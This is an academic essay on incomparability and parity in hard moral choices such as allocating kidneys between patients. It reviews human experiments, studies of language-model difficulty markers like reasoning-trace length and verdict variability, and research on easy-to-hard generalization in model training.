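If you lift two suitcases, one in each hand, you may be unable to tell which is heavier. You may still be unable to tell after someone puts a sock in the left one. The weights can nevertheless be compared, and one suitcase may well be heavier than the other by more than the weight of a sock. Perhaps our sense of the patients' claims is equally imprecise, and we mistake "I can't tell that D+ has the better claim" for "D+ doesn't have the better claim."

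Chang considers this objection powerful and offers several replies, one of which is that ignorance can't explain every case. Someone who tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea may find that neither tastes better to them, and that a slightly more fragrant tea still wouldn't taste better than the coffee. It is hard to see what fact about their own taste they could be missing. This seems right about drinks, but it doesn't obviously extend to kidneys, because people aren't authorities on who deserves a kidney the way they are on what tastes good to them.

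Chang also imagines a committee comparing the written work of two philosophers. The members read everything, discuss it at length, and conclude that neither philosopher has shown more talent. Chang argues that they have positive evidence for this conclusion, not just a lack of evidence that one has shown more talent. Anyone who thinks there is a hidden answer has to explain why careful people so often make the same mistake.

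Another version of the argument doesn't depend on anyone's judgment about a particular pair. It starts with a law career that pays so well that it is better than the career in philosophy, then lowers the salary one dollar at a time until the law career is worse. It seems plausible that a single dollar can't turn the worse career into the better one, so at some salary the law career must be neither better nor worse. If the careers were equal at that salary, fifty cents more would make law better and fifty cents less would make it worse. But those two salaries are only a dollar apart, so the careers can't be equal either.

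Someone who believes in hidden answers will reply that a dollar can make the difference, just as it can determine which of two people earns more. That reply is consistent, but it implies that law becomes the better career at an exact salary, perhaps one that nobody could ever discover.

#### Incomparability and parity

Raz's explanation is that such options are incomparable. According to Constantinescu (2011), in *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy*, Raz counts two options as incomparable when it is false that the first is better, false that it is worse, and false that the two are equally good. Constantinescu says that most philosophers have adopted this definition.

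Chang objects that the definition assumes things can compare in only three ways, as better, worse or equally good. Someone who recognized only "better" and "worse" would wrongly call two equally good options incomparable. Chang thinks that people who recognize only three relations make the same mistake by overlooking a fourth, which she calls being "on a par".

Chang argues that the options in a hard case can still be comparable. Her example is whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Suppose neither was, and they weren't equal either. Chang then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, from Michelangelo down to the hopeless Talentlessi. Mozart was clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. A slight change in one respect doesn't seem enough to make two comparable people incomparable, so we can work back up the series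 one step at a time and conclude that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too.

Chang accepts that this argument works only where gains in one respect can be balanced against losses in another. Where they can't, a small change might well make incomparable options comparable. For example, some economists have held that nobody can compare one person's well-being with another's, and that one situation is better than another only if it is better for someone and worse for no one. Under that rule, a tiny gain for one person can be enough to make two situations comparable.

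The argument may also make the same mistake as a well-known paradox. A million grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain never seems to stop it being a heap, so a single grain must be a heap too. The mistake has something to do with the vagueness of "heap", and "comparable" might be vague in the same way.

#### Vagueness

Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, gives vagueness a larger role. He holds one option fixed and varies the other along a continuous range. For the kidney patients, we could keep C unchanged and vary the number of years D would gain from zero to sixty. C has the better claim at the bottom of the range, and D has it at the top. In between there may be a zone where neither seems to have the better claim, and the dispute is about what is true there.

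Raz and Chang hold that throughout the zone it is false that D has the better claim and false that C does. Broome argues that the zone would then need sharp edges, with an exact number of years, down to the second, at which D's claim becomes better than C's. His argument depends on what he calls the collapsing principle, which says that if it is false that C has the better claim, but not false that D does, then D has the better claim.

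Broome supports the principle with a story about Canberra, where each new suburb takes the name of the greatest Australian who doesn't yet have one. Two people are left, Exe and Wye. It is false that Wye is the greater Australian, but not false that Exe is. Exe should obviously get the suburb, and Broome thinks this could be obvious only if Exe is the greater. If the upper edge of the zone were blurred, then for some number of years it would be false that C has the better claim and unclear whether D does. D would then have the better claim by the principle, so the case wouldn't be unclear after all.

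If the edges can't be blurred, either they are sharp or the whole zone is vague. Sharp edges seem implausible. On the vagueness view, within the zone it is neither true nor false that D has the better claim, just as it may be neither true nor false that a certain orange is redder than a certain purple.

Philosophers have since found exceptions to the collapsing principle, and Broome now accepts that it isn't always true. One exception involves a traveler who wants to visit a large country but doesn't otherwise care about size. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. For this traveler, it is false that Ireland is a better destination than France, and not false that France is better than Ireland. But France isn't definitely better, because it isn't definitely large. The vagueness view doesn't depend on the principle, though, and Elson defends it without the principle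 in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, arguing that vagueness can explain most of what is puzzling about these cases.

If the view is right, the small-improvement argument doesn't prove what Raz thought it did, because we can say only that neither patient definitely has the better claim, which is weaker than step 1. *The small improvement argument* (2008) makes this criticism and concludes that the argument doesn't distinguish incomparability from the indeterminacy that vague comparisons produce.

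Chang replies that hard comparisons don't behave like borderline cases. Suppose Jack has to sort people into "bald" and "not bald", and Herbert is a borderline case. Jack could reasonably toss a coin, and if Jill sorts Herbert the other way, they don't really disagree. But if Jack and Jill disagree about whether keeping a certain promise is morally better than making many people happy, tossing a coin can't settle it, and each of them could give arguments.

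I find it hard to see this as decisive for "morally better".

People also argue about how to apply a vague word when something important depends on it. They would argue about who counts as "bald", for example, if bald people paid less tax. Chang asks us to imagine that nothing depends on how Jack sorts the cases, but people may struggle to imagine this when the phrase is "morally better".

### Do people judge as the argument assumes?

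Philosophers had mostly relied on their own judgments about these examples. Messerli and Reuter (2016), in *Hard cases of comparison*, tested whether other people share those judgments. They asked 99 people to compare a successful career as a lawyer with one as an artist, and 42 said that neither was better. When the researchers added two days of holiday to the law career, 33 of the 42 still said that neither was better. Another group compared careers at two similar law firms. When one career came with extra holiday, 85 percent of those who had said that neither was better judged that career better, as we would expect if they had thought the two equal.

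The argument also requires people to think that the law career with extra holiday is better than the same career without it. Only 20 of the 33 did, so 20 of the original 99 gave all three judgments that the argument depends on. A second study, about going out with friends or doing sports, had similar results.

It may seem odd to deny that extra holiday is an improvement. To look into this, Reuter and Messerli (2017), in *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice*, asked 151 people to name two drinks, two events or two courses of study, neither of which they considered better. They then offered a 5 percent discount on one of the two.

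| Choice | Discount didn't settle it | Of these, thought the discount made that option better than before |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks | 21 people | 6 |
| Events | 14 people | 3 |
| Courses of study | 29 people | 17 |

When Reuter and Messerli put the last question to other people on its own, between 85 and 91 percent said the discounted option was better. So people normally recognize the improvement, but many seem to dismiss it as trivial after ignoring it in a harder comparison. If they dismiss it, its failure to settle their choice is no evidence that the options were unequal, because two equally good drinks would produce the same answers. Researchers who use small improvements to detect indeterminacy therefore need to ask whether each participant regards the change as an improvement.

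The pattern was more common for courses of study than for drinks or events, perhaps because the choice of course matters more. In a further study, participants chose between two countries to live in, one of which came with an extra dollar a week. Among those for whom the dollar didn't settle the choice, 33 percent showed the full pattern when the stay was one year and 52 percent when it was 25 years, but the difference was not quite statistically significant.

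Reuter and Messerli also asked whether it would be appropriate to decide by tossing a coin. People for whom the discount didn't settle the choice accepted the coin about as often as people for whom it did (52 and 56 percent for courses of study, for example). The importance of the choice mattered more. Seventy-five percent accepted a coin toss for a year abroad, but only 50 percent for 25 years. This is evidence against the idea that people consider coin tosses inappropriate specifically in hard comparisons. It doesn't refute Chang's argument about Jack and Jill, which concerns whether a coin can settle which option is better. Someone can think a coin is a fair way to choose between two countries without thinking it reveals which country is better.

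Messerli and Reuter also tried to test incomparability directly. They took 71 people who thought that neither law nor architecture was the better career, and asked how many extra days of holiday would make them choose one of the two. The average was about nine. The researchers reasoned that if the careers were incomparable, people would be choosing the holiday rather than the career, so those who valued holidays more should need fewer days. They found almost no correlation (−0.07) and concluded that people can roughly compare the careers. This is weak evidence, because with so few people the true correlation could be as strong as about −0.3. People who value holidays more should also need fewer days even if the careers are comparable, because each day adds more to the career's overall value for them.

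None of these experiments involved a moral question, so they can't show how often moral comparisons fit the argument. They do show that some people make the judgments the argument relies on and many don't.

### Could behavior reveal that there is no answer?

If indeterminacy is a kind of vagueness, people should respond to hard moral cases as they do to borderline cases of ordinary words. In *Natural categories* (1978), McCloskey and Glucksberg asked people whether things belonged to a category, such as whether a stroke is a disease. On borderline items, people disagreed with one another, and many gave a different answer when asked again weeks later. People also tend to answer slowly when an item is near the edge of a category. Hard moral cases produce the same disagreement, changed answers and slowness, but so do close decisions, including those about matters of fact. So the resemblance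 doesn't show that hard moral cases are vague.

People's judgments about vague words don't establish that the words lack sharp boundaries. In *On the Psychology of Vague Predicates* (1999), Bonini and colleagues asked people about words such as "tall" and argued that people treat them as if they had a boundary whose location is unknown. If so, people may think and behave the same way when they face a borderline case as when they don't know a fact.

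A more promising approach is to let people say that they don't know. Hampton and colleagues tried this in *The Rumsfeld Effect* (2012). If people can tell which questions they are unsure about, they should answer "don't know" to those, and their other answers should be more consistent when they are asked again on a later day. This happened with factual questions, but not with questions about the meanings of words. People seem to recognize gaps in their factual knowledge more reliably than they recognize borderline cases. Researchers could run the same test on moral dilemmas. If a "don't know" option made no difference to consistency, moral uncertainty would look less like ordinary factual ignorance. But the option could also make no difference if moral questions have answers and people are bad at recognizing when they don't know them.

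Researchers might learn more from small improvements if they also gave people time to investigate. In the choice between C and D, they could find the range of extra years for D over which a person can't say who has the better claim. If the person is merely ignorant, the range should shrink as they learn and think more, just as a better scale can detect smaller differences between two suitcases. If the comparison is indeterminate, the range might shrink at first, as the person clears up confusions, and then stop shrinking. Nobody appears to have run this experiment on moral cases.

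A range that kept shrinking would be good evidence that the person had been uncertain about something they could work out. If it stopped shrinking, there might be no exact number of years at which D's claim becomes better, or there might be one that no amount of thought could reveal. A person would hesitate, waver and ignore small improvements either way, because a fact that nobody can detect has no effect on anyone's behavior. Behavioral markers can therefore help identify ignorance that people can overcome, but they can't distinguish a question with no answer from one whose answer nobody could ever find.

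## Do language models find the same moral cases hard?

Measuring how hard people find a moral question is slow, especially when researchers have to ask the same participants again. A language model can answer the same question a hundred times in an afternoon, and its earlier answers don't affect later ones unless someone includes them in the prompt. If models respond differently to the cases that people find hard, developers could use those responses to sort moral data by difficulty quickly.

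### Four markers for models

Each marker for a model has a rough human counterpart.

| Marker for models | Human counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning-trace length | Response time | Leaves out reading time, but depends on the model's writing habits and settings |
| Variation across repeated samples | Response stability | The user can turn the randomness up or down |
| Stated confidence | Confidence rating | May depend more on the model than on the question |
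| Disagreement between models | Rater disagreement | Models learn from much of the same text |

Reasoning-trace length is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that a model writes as reasoning before it answers. It depends on the model's habits of style as well as on the difficulty of the question. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) forced a model to begin its reasoning about school math problems with a particular word. Traces that began with "Okay" or "Alright" were substantially longer than traces that began with "To" or "First" on the same problems.

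A model's answers to the same question vary because it picks each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, and at a temperature of zero a model gives the same answer nearly every time, even when the case is close. Researchers can therefore compare two cases only if they use the same settings for both.

Disagreement between models is weaker evidence than disagreement between people, because models aren't independent raters. Five models may all approve of throwing the switch in the trolley problem because they all learned from the same philosophy textbooks. (Researchers can also estimate difficulty from how many models answer a question correctly, but this requires a correct answer.)

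### Judging hate speech

The best evidence on whether trace length follows human response time when a task has no correct answers comes from content moderation. Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, showed each of 1,854 American adults 15 pairs of invented social media posts. They had to choose which post in each pair was more likely to break a hate-speech policy based on the one used by X. The posts varied at random in the slur they contained, swearing, topic, the author's race and gender, replies and likes. Six reasoning models, released between March 2025 and April 2026, judged the same pairs.

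Davidson expected the choice to be easy when one post contained a much more offensive word than the other, because people could pick that post and ignore everything else. When both posts contained the same slur, or neither contained one, people would have to consider details such as the topic or the number of likes. People took about 31 percent longer on these pairs than on the others. The models also wrote more tokens on these pairs, from 51 percent more for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 306 percent more for Qwen 3.5 9B.

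The correlation between a person's response time and a model's trace length was low for single decisions, but rose when Davidson averaged over similar pairs. The last column of the table gives an estimate of the highest correlation possible, given the noise in the human averages.

| Pairs averaged together if they shared | Groups | Correlation (range over six models) | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
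| Nothing (single decisions) | – | 0.15–0.19 | – |
| Slurs, topics and authors' identities | 4,284 | 0.35–0.41 | 0.43 |
| Slurs and topics | 420 | 0.74–0.80 | 0.88 |
| Slurs | 28 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.99 |

Averaging raises the correlation because the time one person takes over one pair depends mostly on things other than the pair's difficulty, such as distraction. Davidson estimates that the features of the posts explain about 6.6 percent of the variation in single response times, after adjusting for each person's usual speed. Even a perfect measure of those features' effects would correlate with single response times at only √0.066, or 0.26. If we average the times for 64 equally difficult pairs, about the size of a group in the third row, the noise variance shrinks by a factor of 64. Difficulty then explains 0.066 / (0.066 + 0.934/64), or 82 percent, of the variation in the averages, so the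 highest possible correlation is about 0.90.

This works only if the pairs in a group are similarly difficult. When Davidson randomly assigned pairs to groups of the same sizes, the correlations stayed between 0.14 and 0.19, because the differences in difficulty averaged out along with the noise.

The high correlations therefore show that people and models take longer over the same kinds of pairs. A single trace is a poor predictor of how long a particular person will take over a particular pair, but another person's response time would probably be an even worse one. If two people's response times were related only through the features of the posts, they would correlate at only about 0.07.

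Most moral datasets don't contain hundreds of near-identical cases to average over. Researchers could instead average many people's response times on each case, but Davidson showed each pair to only one person, so the experiment can't show how well trace length would predict that average. Davidson reviews a 2025 study by De Varda and colleagues that did average over people, on seven reasoning tasks. Within tasks, trace length correlated with average response time at 0.34 to 0.89, but those tasks had correct answers.

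Davidson's design is strong because it set the difficulty in advance. If researchers decide afterwards that the slow cases were the hard ones, as Greene and colleagues did for their brain scans, they can't rule out that those cases just had longer texts. Longer texts might also lead to longer traces, producing a correlation unrelated to difficulty. Davidson assigned the slurs at random and used posts of similar length, so the extra time must have come from how the two slurs compared. The posts were also new, so the models couldn't have memorized answers.

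The experiment doesn't show that people and models reason in the same way. The task was also to decide which post broke a policy, and that isn't quite a moral question. Someone could think the policy is wrong and still find it easy to apply.

Models also agreed with people less often on the pairs that produced long traces. On the 20 percent of pairs where a model wrote the most, it chose the same post as the human participant 51 to 63 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. On the 20 percent where it wrote the least, they agreed 75 to 95 percent of the time.

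Trace length may predict how much people disagree better than it predicts their response times. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), people and models judged how likely various conclusions were. The length of Gemini 3's traces correlated at 0.50 with how much people's answers varied. The highest correlation between any model's trace length and human response time was 0.25.

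### Long traces and failed attempts

People and models can take longer on the same problems and still behave differently once they are stuck. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalyzed three tasks that have correct answers, using de Varda and colleagues' data. The main task was a set of 400 visual puzzles in which people had to work out a rule and fill in a grid. Five reasoning models tended to produce longer traces on the puzzles that took people longer, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.30.

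Wang then compared successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle. People's successful attempts lasted about 27 percent longer than their failed ones, but models' failed attempts produced traces about 26 percent longer than successful ones. Each model tried each puzzle only once, so the 26 percent figure comes from comparing different models on the same puzzle.

Some people seem to have given up early. Among failed human attempts, the quickest quarter had a median of 16 changes to the grid, and the slowest quarter had 79. Failed traces contained more hesitation words, such as "wait" and "hmm", than successful traces of the same length.

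The pattern was similar in a task about everyday physical and social situations, though the result for people was less certain. In a task about relations between things, Wang analyzed people and models separately and found that successful attempts were longer than unsuccessful ones for both. A joint analysis still found a difference between people and models, but each model had made only five to eight errors.

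A hopeless case can therefore look easy in human response times, because people give up, and very hard in trace lengths, because models keep going. When a moral question has no agreed answer, researchers can't check which attempts failed, as they can with a puzzle, so it is difficult to tell whether a model that produces a long trace is weighing the considerations carefully or repeating itself.

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave models dilemmas from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault. One reasoning model, QwQ-32B, kept switching between alternatives with the words "but wait". It changed its verdict 22.9 percent of the time when the researchers altered the prompt, compared with 17.2 to 18.7 percent for three other reasoning models.

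How sophisticated a trace sounds is probably an even worse guide to difficulty. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) scored models' explanations of six dilemmas by stage of moral reasoning. Average scores ranged only from 5.28 for a dilemma about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem. Human reasoning varies more from one dilemma to another.

### Which cases divide models?

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested whether models agree more when they reason first. In spring 2026, five models judged each of 100 scenarios three times with reasoning off (or, for Gemini, at its minimum) and three times with it on. The scenarios included trolley problems, harmless taboo violations, and policy questions such as whether to edit the genes of embryos.

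| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Verdicts that changed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% |

The companies offer different controls over reasoning, and Madur mostly used the lightest setting available for each model. The 80-fold difference between Qwen and Claude in the second column therefore doesn't mean that the scenarios were 80 times as hard for Qwen. Researchers should compare a trace only with other traces from the same model under the same settings.

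Without reasoning, all five models gave the same verdict on 79 scenarios. Agreement on the other 21 was close to chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.08. This low alpha is less striking than it looks, because Madur selected these scenarios for containing a disagreement. With five models and two possible verdicts, every such scenario must split four to one or three to two. The average agreement implies about 15 four-to-one splits and 6 three-to-two splits, so only one model dissented on most disputed scenarios.

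With reasoning, alpha on the disputed scenarios rose to 0.23. The 95 percent confidence interval for the increase ran from −0.05 to 0.36, so the true effect could be zero. Selection may also explain some of the increase, because scenarios chosen for one round of disagreement will tend to show more agreement the next time. Unanimous scenarios will likewise tend to show less agreement, and reasoning did produce a dissenting verdict on four of the 79. Across all 100 scenarios, alpha hardly changed (0.78 without reasoning and 0.79 with it).

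Each model usually repeated its own verdict. Its three samples differed on only 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model and mode. The models therefore resemble people who firmly disagree with each other more than people who are each torn, although Madur set the temperature to zero for three of the five models, which makes repetition likely.

The disputed scenarios included versions of the footbridge case, torture to find a ticking bomb, and autonomous weapons. Philosophers also disagree about these, but Madur collected no human judgments, so the study can't show whether ordinary people would too.

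Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that models disagreed more on dilemmas where their traces showed more signs of hesitation. They used another model to flag traces in which a model rechecked the facts or reconsidered its first verdict. Models agreed on 24.6 percent of the dilemmas where this was most common and 81.7 percent of those where it was least common. These two markers of difficulty therefore seem to pick out many of the same cases.

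*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) also connects models' uncertainty to human disagreement, using many tasks in which people assign texts to categories. For most of the open models tested, answers varied more between prompts when human coders disagreed about the text. Models from Mistral were the main exception. People also disagreed more about longer texts, but length had no clear effect on the models, so some of the texts that divided people may just have been tiring to read.

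### Asking the same model again

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to judge each of 200 moral dilemmas 15 times. Verdicts that varied more across these samples were also more likely to change when the researchers edited the story, for example by telling it in the third person (correlations of 0.23 to 0.49).

But sampling with one fixed prompt can make a model look more certain than it is. When given the same prompt three times, the four models gave differing verdicts on an average of 8.3 percent of dilemmas. When the researchers asked for the explanation before the verdict instead of after it, 22.8 percent of verdicts changed. Anyone using repeated sampling to measure difficulty should therefore vary the prompt as well.

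Newer models also tend to be more decisive. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models 302 of the dilemmas that Scherrer and colleagues had designed to be ambiguous. They asked about each dilemma 60 times, varying the wording and the order of the options. Models available in 2023 were often split almost evenly between the two actions, but most companies' newer models more consistently refused to break the moral rule. The dilemmas hadn't become any easier, so a ranking of cases by how much a model's answers vary could become outdated when a new model is released.

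Dickerson and colleagues compared this kind of variation with the variation in people's choices between kidney patients. They gave models from 2024 and early 2025 the same 14 pairs of patients that people had judged, and ran each model 60 times at a temperature of 1. People chose the less popular patient in a pair 17.3 percent of the time. For individual models, the figure ranged from 0.2 percent (Llama 3.3 70B) to 6.2 percent (Claude 3.5 Haiku).

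Sixty runs of one model are more like one person asked 60 times than like 60 different people, so they should vary less. When Boerstler and colleagues asked the same participants repeatedly, they repeated their usual choice about 99 percent of the time on agreed pairs and 86 percent on disputed ones. Dickerson and colleagues defend their comparison on the practical grounds that a hospital relying on one model would get that model's answer every time, which would hide people's disagreement.

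They also gave the models pairs from Boerstler and colleagues' experiments. The models nearly always agreed with people on the easy pairs. They didn't hesitate over the disputed pairs, but on several of these most models chose the patient whom most people had not. The models gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and working hours, and less to time on the waiting list.

### Coin flips and fine-tuning

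Giving the models a way to express indecision made little difference. When Dickerson and colleagues added the option of flipping a coin, every model chose it less often than people did, and most hardly ever chose it. Rewording the option as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" had little effect on how often the models chose it.

Dickerson and colleagues then fine-tuned four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by the 132 people in McElfresh and colleagues' experiment on indecision. On new decisions by the same people, with the coin flip allowed, the models' accuracy rose from 41–46 percent to 56–66 percent. The models had never flipped a coin before the training but often did afterward.

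More than 60 percent of the language models' coin flips were on decisions where the person had picked a patient, and the models did not flip a coin on more than 75 percent of the decisions where the person had. Some of these errors were unavoidable, because the models had information about the two patients but not about the person choosing, and people differ in when and why they flip a coin. Two simpler statistical models trained on the same data reached 64 and 67 percent accuracy, about the same as the best language model.

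Newer models sometimes choose to let chance decide far more often than people do. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without reasoning. In one set of cases, two patients needed a kidney, and the only difference between them was that one had damaged their health by drinking, smoking or taking drugs, and had since stopped. About 68 percent of people gave the kidney to the other patient. Models did so 9 percent of the time with reasoning and 25 percent without it. Nearly all the models usually chose to decide at random.

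This doesn't mean that the models found the choice difficult. They rated deciding by past behavior as unfair (5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.9 for people). In most of the reasoning traces that Hosseini and colleagues examined, the model first acknowledged that the patient was responsible for the behavior, then set this aside to treat patients equally. Choosing at random can therefore be a confident answer, as it may have been for some of McElfresh and colleagues' participants.

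The results seem to conflict with those of Dickerson and colleagues, but Hosseini and colleagues found the same preference when they called the option "flip a coin". They attribute the difference to the cases. Their patients were otherwise identical, while many of the earlier pairs gave the models an acceptable reason to prefer one patient.

### Stated confidence

Confidence ratings are the simplest marker to collect from a model, but also the least reliable. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six leading models were more confident when they were right about an author's age. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher when they were wrong. Some models were consistently more confident than others, as some of Koriat and Adiv's students were. Rescaling would correct for this difference, but not for a model whose ratings don't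 distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Models do better on some other questions. Two of the 15 models in *ConfidenceBench* (2026) gave confidence ratings that matched their accuracy better than a human tester's did, although newer models weren't always better than older ones. Both studies used questions with correct answers. On a moral question, researchers can at most check whether a model is less confident about cases that people find hard.

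Models seem less certain about questions of legal philosophy the more people disagree on them. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) found this pattern when three people and several models answered questions about court opinions and dissents, with "Unknown/Hard to Say" as an option. Most models were also more cautious than the people. When a model and a person gave different answers, usually the model chose "Unknown/Hard to Say" and the person took a side.

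*Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) found no such link for a cheap commercial model that returns a probability instead of text. Yadav gave the model 142,658 online comments, each of which several people had labeled as toxic or not. How close the model's probability was to 50 percent had almost no correlation with how much the raters disagreed (−0.04). Repeating the question didn't help predict disagreement either, because the probability hardly changed over five repetitions.

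Breaking the question up worked much better. Yadav also asked the model six questions about each comment, such as whether it was a threat, an insult or obscene, and measured how uncertain the model was across them. This uncertainty correlated with the raters' disagreement at 0.60. On a different dataset, about hate speech, the correlation was only 0.15, probably because people disagreed about things the six questions didn't cover. A developer using this method on moral dilemmas would therefore need to know roughly what people disagree about before choosing the questions.

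## What happens when models train on easy tasks and are tested on hard ones?

Researchers have mostly studied easy-to-hard generalization with questions that have known answers, such as school science and competition mathematics, so that they can check whether the model is right.

### The basic experiment

Researchers rank the questions from easy to hard, train a copy of a model on the easy ones, and test it on hard questions it hasn't seen. They compare its score with those of two other copies, one without this training and one trained on equally many hard questions. The first comparison is needed because the model might already have answered many of the hard questions correctly, and the second because even training on hard questions may leave it far from a perfect score.

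Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, combine the three scores into the share of the gap that easy training recovers:

share recovered = (easy-trained − untrained) / (hard-trained − untrained).

Suppose the untrained copy gets 60 percent of the hard questions right, the easy-trained copy 76 percent and the hard-trained copy 80 percent. Hard training gains 20 points and easy training gains 16, so the share recovered is 16/20, or 80 percent. The share is negative if easy training makes the model worse, and exceeds 100 percent if easy training works better than hard training. When hard training barely helps, small changes in score change the share a lot. With scores of 60, 61 and 62, the share is 50 percent, and one more point for the easy-trained copy would raise it to 100 percent.

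### Early results

Hase and colleagues mainly tested the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open language model. In the main experiments, "training" meant only putting eight or ten solved examples in the prompt. The last column of the table gives 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Hard test questions | Easy examples | Hard examples | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC) | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 96% ± 10 |
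| Science and mathematics (MMLU) | High school | College | 97% ± 59 |
| General knowledge (StrategyQA) | 1–2 reasoning steps | 4–5 steps | 72% ± 93 |
| Math word problems (GSM8K) | 2–3 reasoning steps | 6–11 steps | 79% ± 60 |

For school science, easy examples were nearly as good as hard ones, but the other three intervals are too wide to support a firm conclusion. The share of the gap recovered also fell when the examples were much easier than the test. On college questions, eighth-grade science examples recovered 74 percent of the gap and third-grade examples recovered 57 percent.

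Hase and colleagues think the easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has, since ten third-grade science questions can't teach it college physics. They also couldn't rule out that the models had already been trained on some of the test questions, which are public.

Besides school grade and reasoning steps, they ranked questions by expert ratings, the kind of thinking required, question length, answer length, and how much probability smaller models gave to the right answer. Models generally did worse on harder questions by each of these measures. But the measures correlated only weakly with one another, so a question could be hard by one measure and easy by another.

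Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, used MATH, a set of competition problems graded by difficulty from 1 to 5, and treated levels 1 to 3 as easy. A 34-billion-parameter model trained to write solutions solved 32.2 percent of a test covering all levels when trained only on easy problems, and 35.4 percent when trained on every level.

Sun and colleagues then trained reward models, which score other models' solutions, on the easy problems alone. For each test problem, a solver wrote many solutions, and their final answers were put to a vote. Weighting the votes by the reward model's scores gave better results than a simple majority, and the advantage was larger on hard problems. They conclude that the ability to judge solutions carries over to hard problems better than the ability to write solutions.

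A reward model can also train a solver through reinforcement learning, in which the solver tries answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In one run, a smaller solver improved from 28.2 to 45.4 percent on easy problems, but only from 12.2 to 14.9 percent on hard ones. In another, a solver with human supervision only on easy problems scored 34.0 percent overall, compared with 33.0 percent for the best earlier solver, which had trained on all levels. Because training on easy problems sometimes gave better results than training on all levels, Sun and colleagues chose not to report the share of the gap recovered.

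### Sorting questions by what models find hard

These two studies relied mostly on human ideas of difficulty. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured difficulty by language models' mistakes instead. They collected the answers of thousands of models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that records models' results on standard tests. They fitted the Rasch model to each dataset, with language models as the test-takers and a correct answer in place of a consequentialist one.

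| Dataset | Kind of question | Questions | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science | 1,170 | 5,611 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 5,250 | 4,354 |
| GSM8K | Math word problems | 1,319 | 5,870 |
| MMLU-Pro | Many academic subjects | 12,032 | 4,359 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 1,324 | 4,437 |
| MuSR | Long stories, such as murder mysteries | 756 | 4,433 |

The estimates also worked for newer models. Two Qwen3 models that were not used to set the scale did worse as the estimated difficulty of the questions rose.

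Kordi and colleagues divided each dataset into ten equal bins, from easiest to hardest. They fine-tuned a model on one bin, adjusting all of its weights, and tested it on the other nine. They repeated this for every bin with seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, and compared each result with the same model's score before fine-tuning.

Models usually improved most on the difficulty bins next to the one they had trained on. The gains shrank as the gap widened, and sometimes turned into losses. On MMLU-Pro, for example, a 14-billion-parameter model that trained on the easiest bin did well on other easy bins but much worse on the harder half. On BBH, training on the hardest bins made the same model worse at easy questions. Larger models were more accurate overall, but they generalized across difficulty levels no better than small ones.

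The results varied by dataset. Training on GSM8K transferred moderately well in Qwen models but hardly at all in Llama models. On ARC, scores barely changed whichever bin the model trained on. This is weak evidence about transfer, because the models don't seem to have learned much from any of the bins. Some bins may also have been too small. Kordi and colleagues left two other datasets out of their main results because models learned little from bins of fewer than 55 questions, but the MuSR bins weren't much larger, at about 76 questions.

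They also compared their scale with human measures such as school grade, expert ratings and question length. Most correlations were weak. The largest were 0.56 for answer length on MATH and 0.49 for the number of reasoning steps on GSM8K, but neither measure tracked difficulty on every benchmark. The number of steps correlated at −0.08 on MATH, and answer length at −0.28 on MMLU-Pro. The MATH figures come only from Level 5 problems, the hardest in the original set, and correlations tend to be weaker when a sample covers a narrow range of difficulty.

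Two of their examples show how the scales can rank questions differently. One high-school question in the hardest bin asks how many voters a pollster must survey for a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points. The usual formula gives 1,536.64, which rounds up to 1,537. The options include both 1,536 and 1,537, so the difficulty may come from the rounding. A college question in the easiest bin asks what to call an enzyme that moves a nitrogen group from one molecule to another. The answer is "transferase", which a model could probably guess from the word alone.

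### Why the results conflict

The choice of difficulty scale could explain much of the conflict. If human and model difficulty are only weakly related, questions that people call easy and hard may be about equally hard for a model. We would then expect similar scores from a copy of the model trained on the easy questions and a copy trained on the hard ones.

To see how large this effect could be, suppose both kinds of difficulty follow a normal distribution and correlate at 0.2.

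| Questions sorted by | Groups compared | Gap in average difficulty for models |
|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty | Easiest and hardest 30% | 0.5 standard deviations |
| Model difficulty | Easiest and hardest 30% | 2.3 standard deviations |
| Model difficulty | Easiest and hardest 10% | 3.5 standard deviations |

On these assumptions, if an experimenter sorted tasks by human difficulty and took the easiest and hardest 30 percent, the jump between the two groups would be only about a seventh as large as the jump between the easiest and hardest of ten bins.

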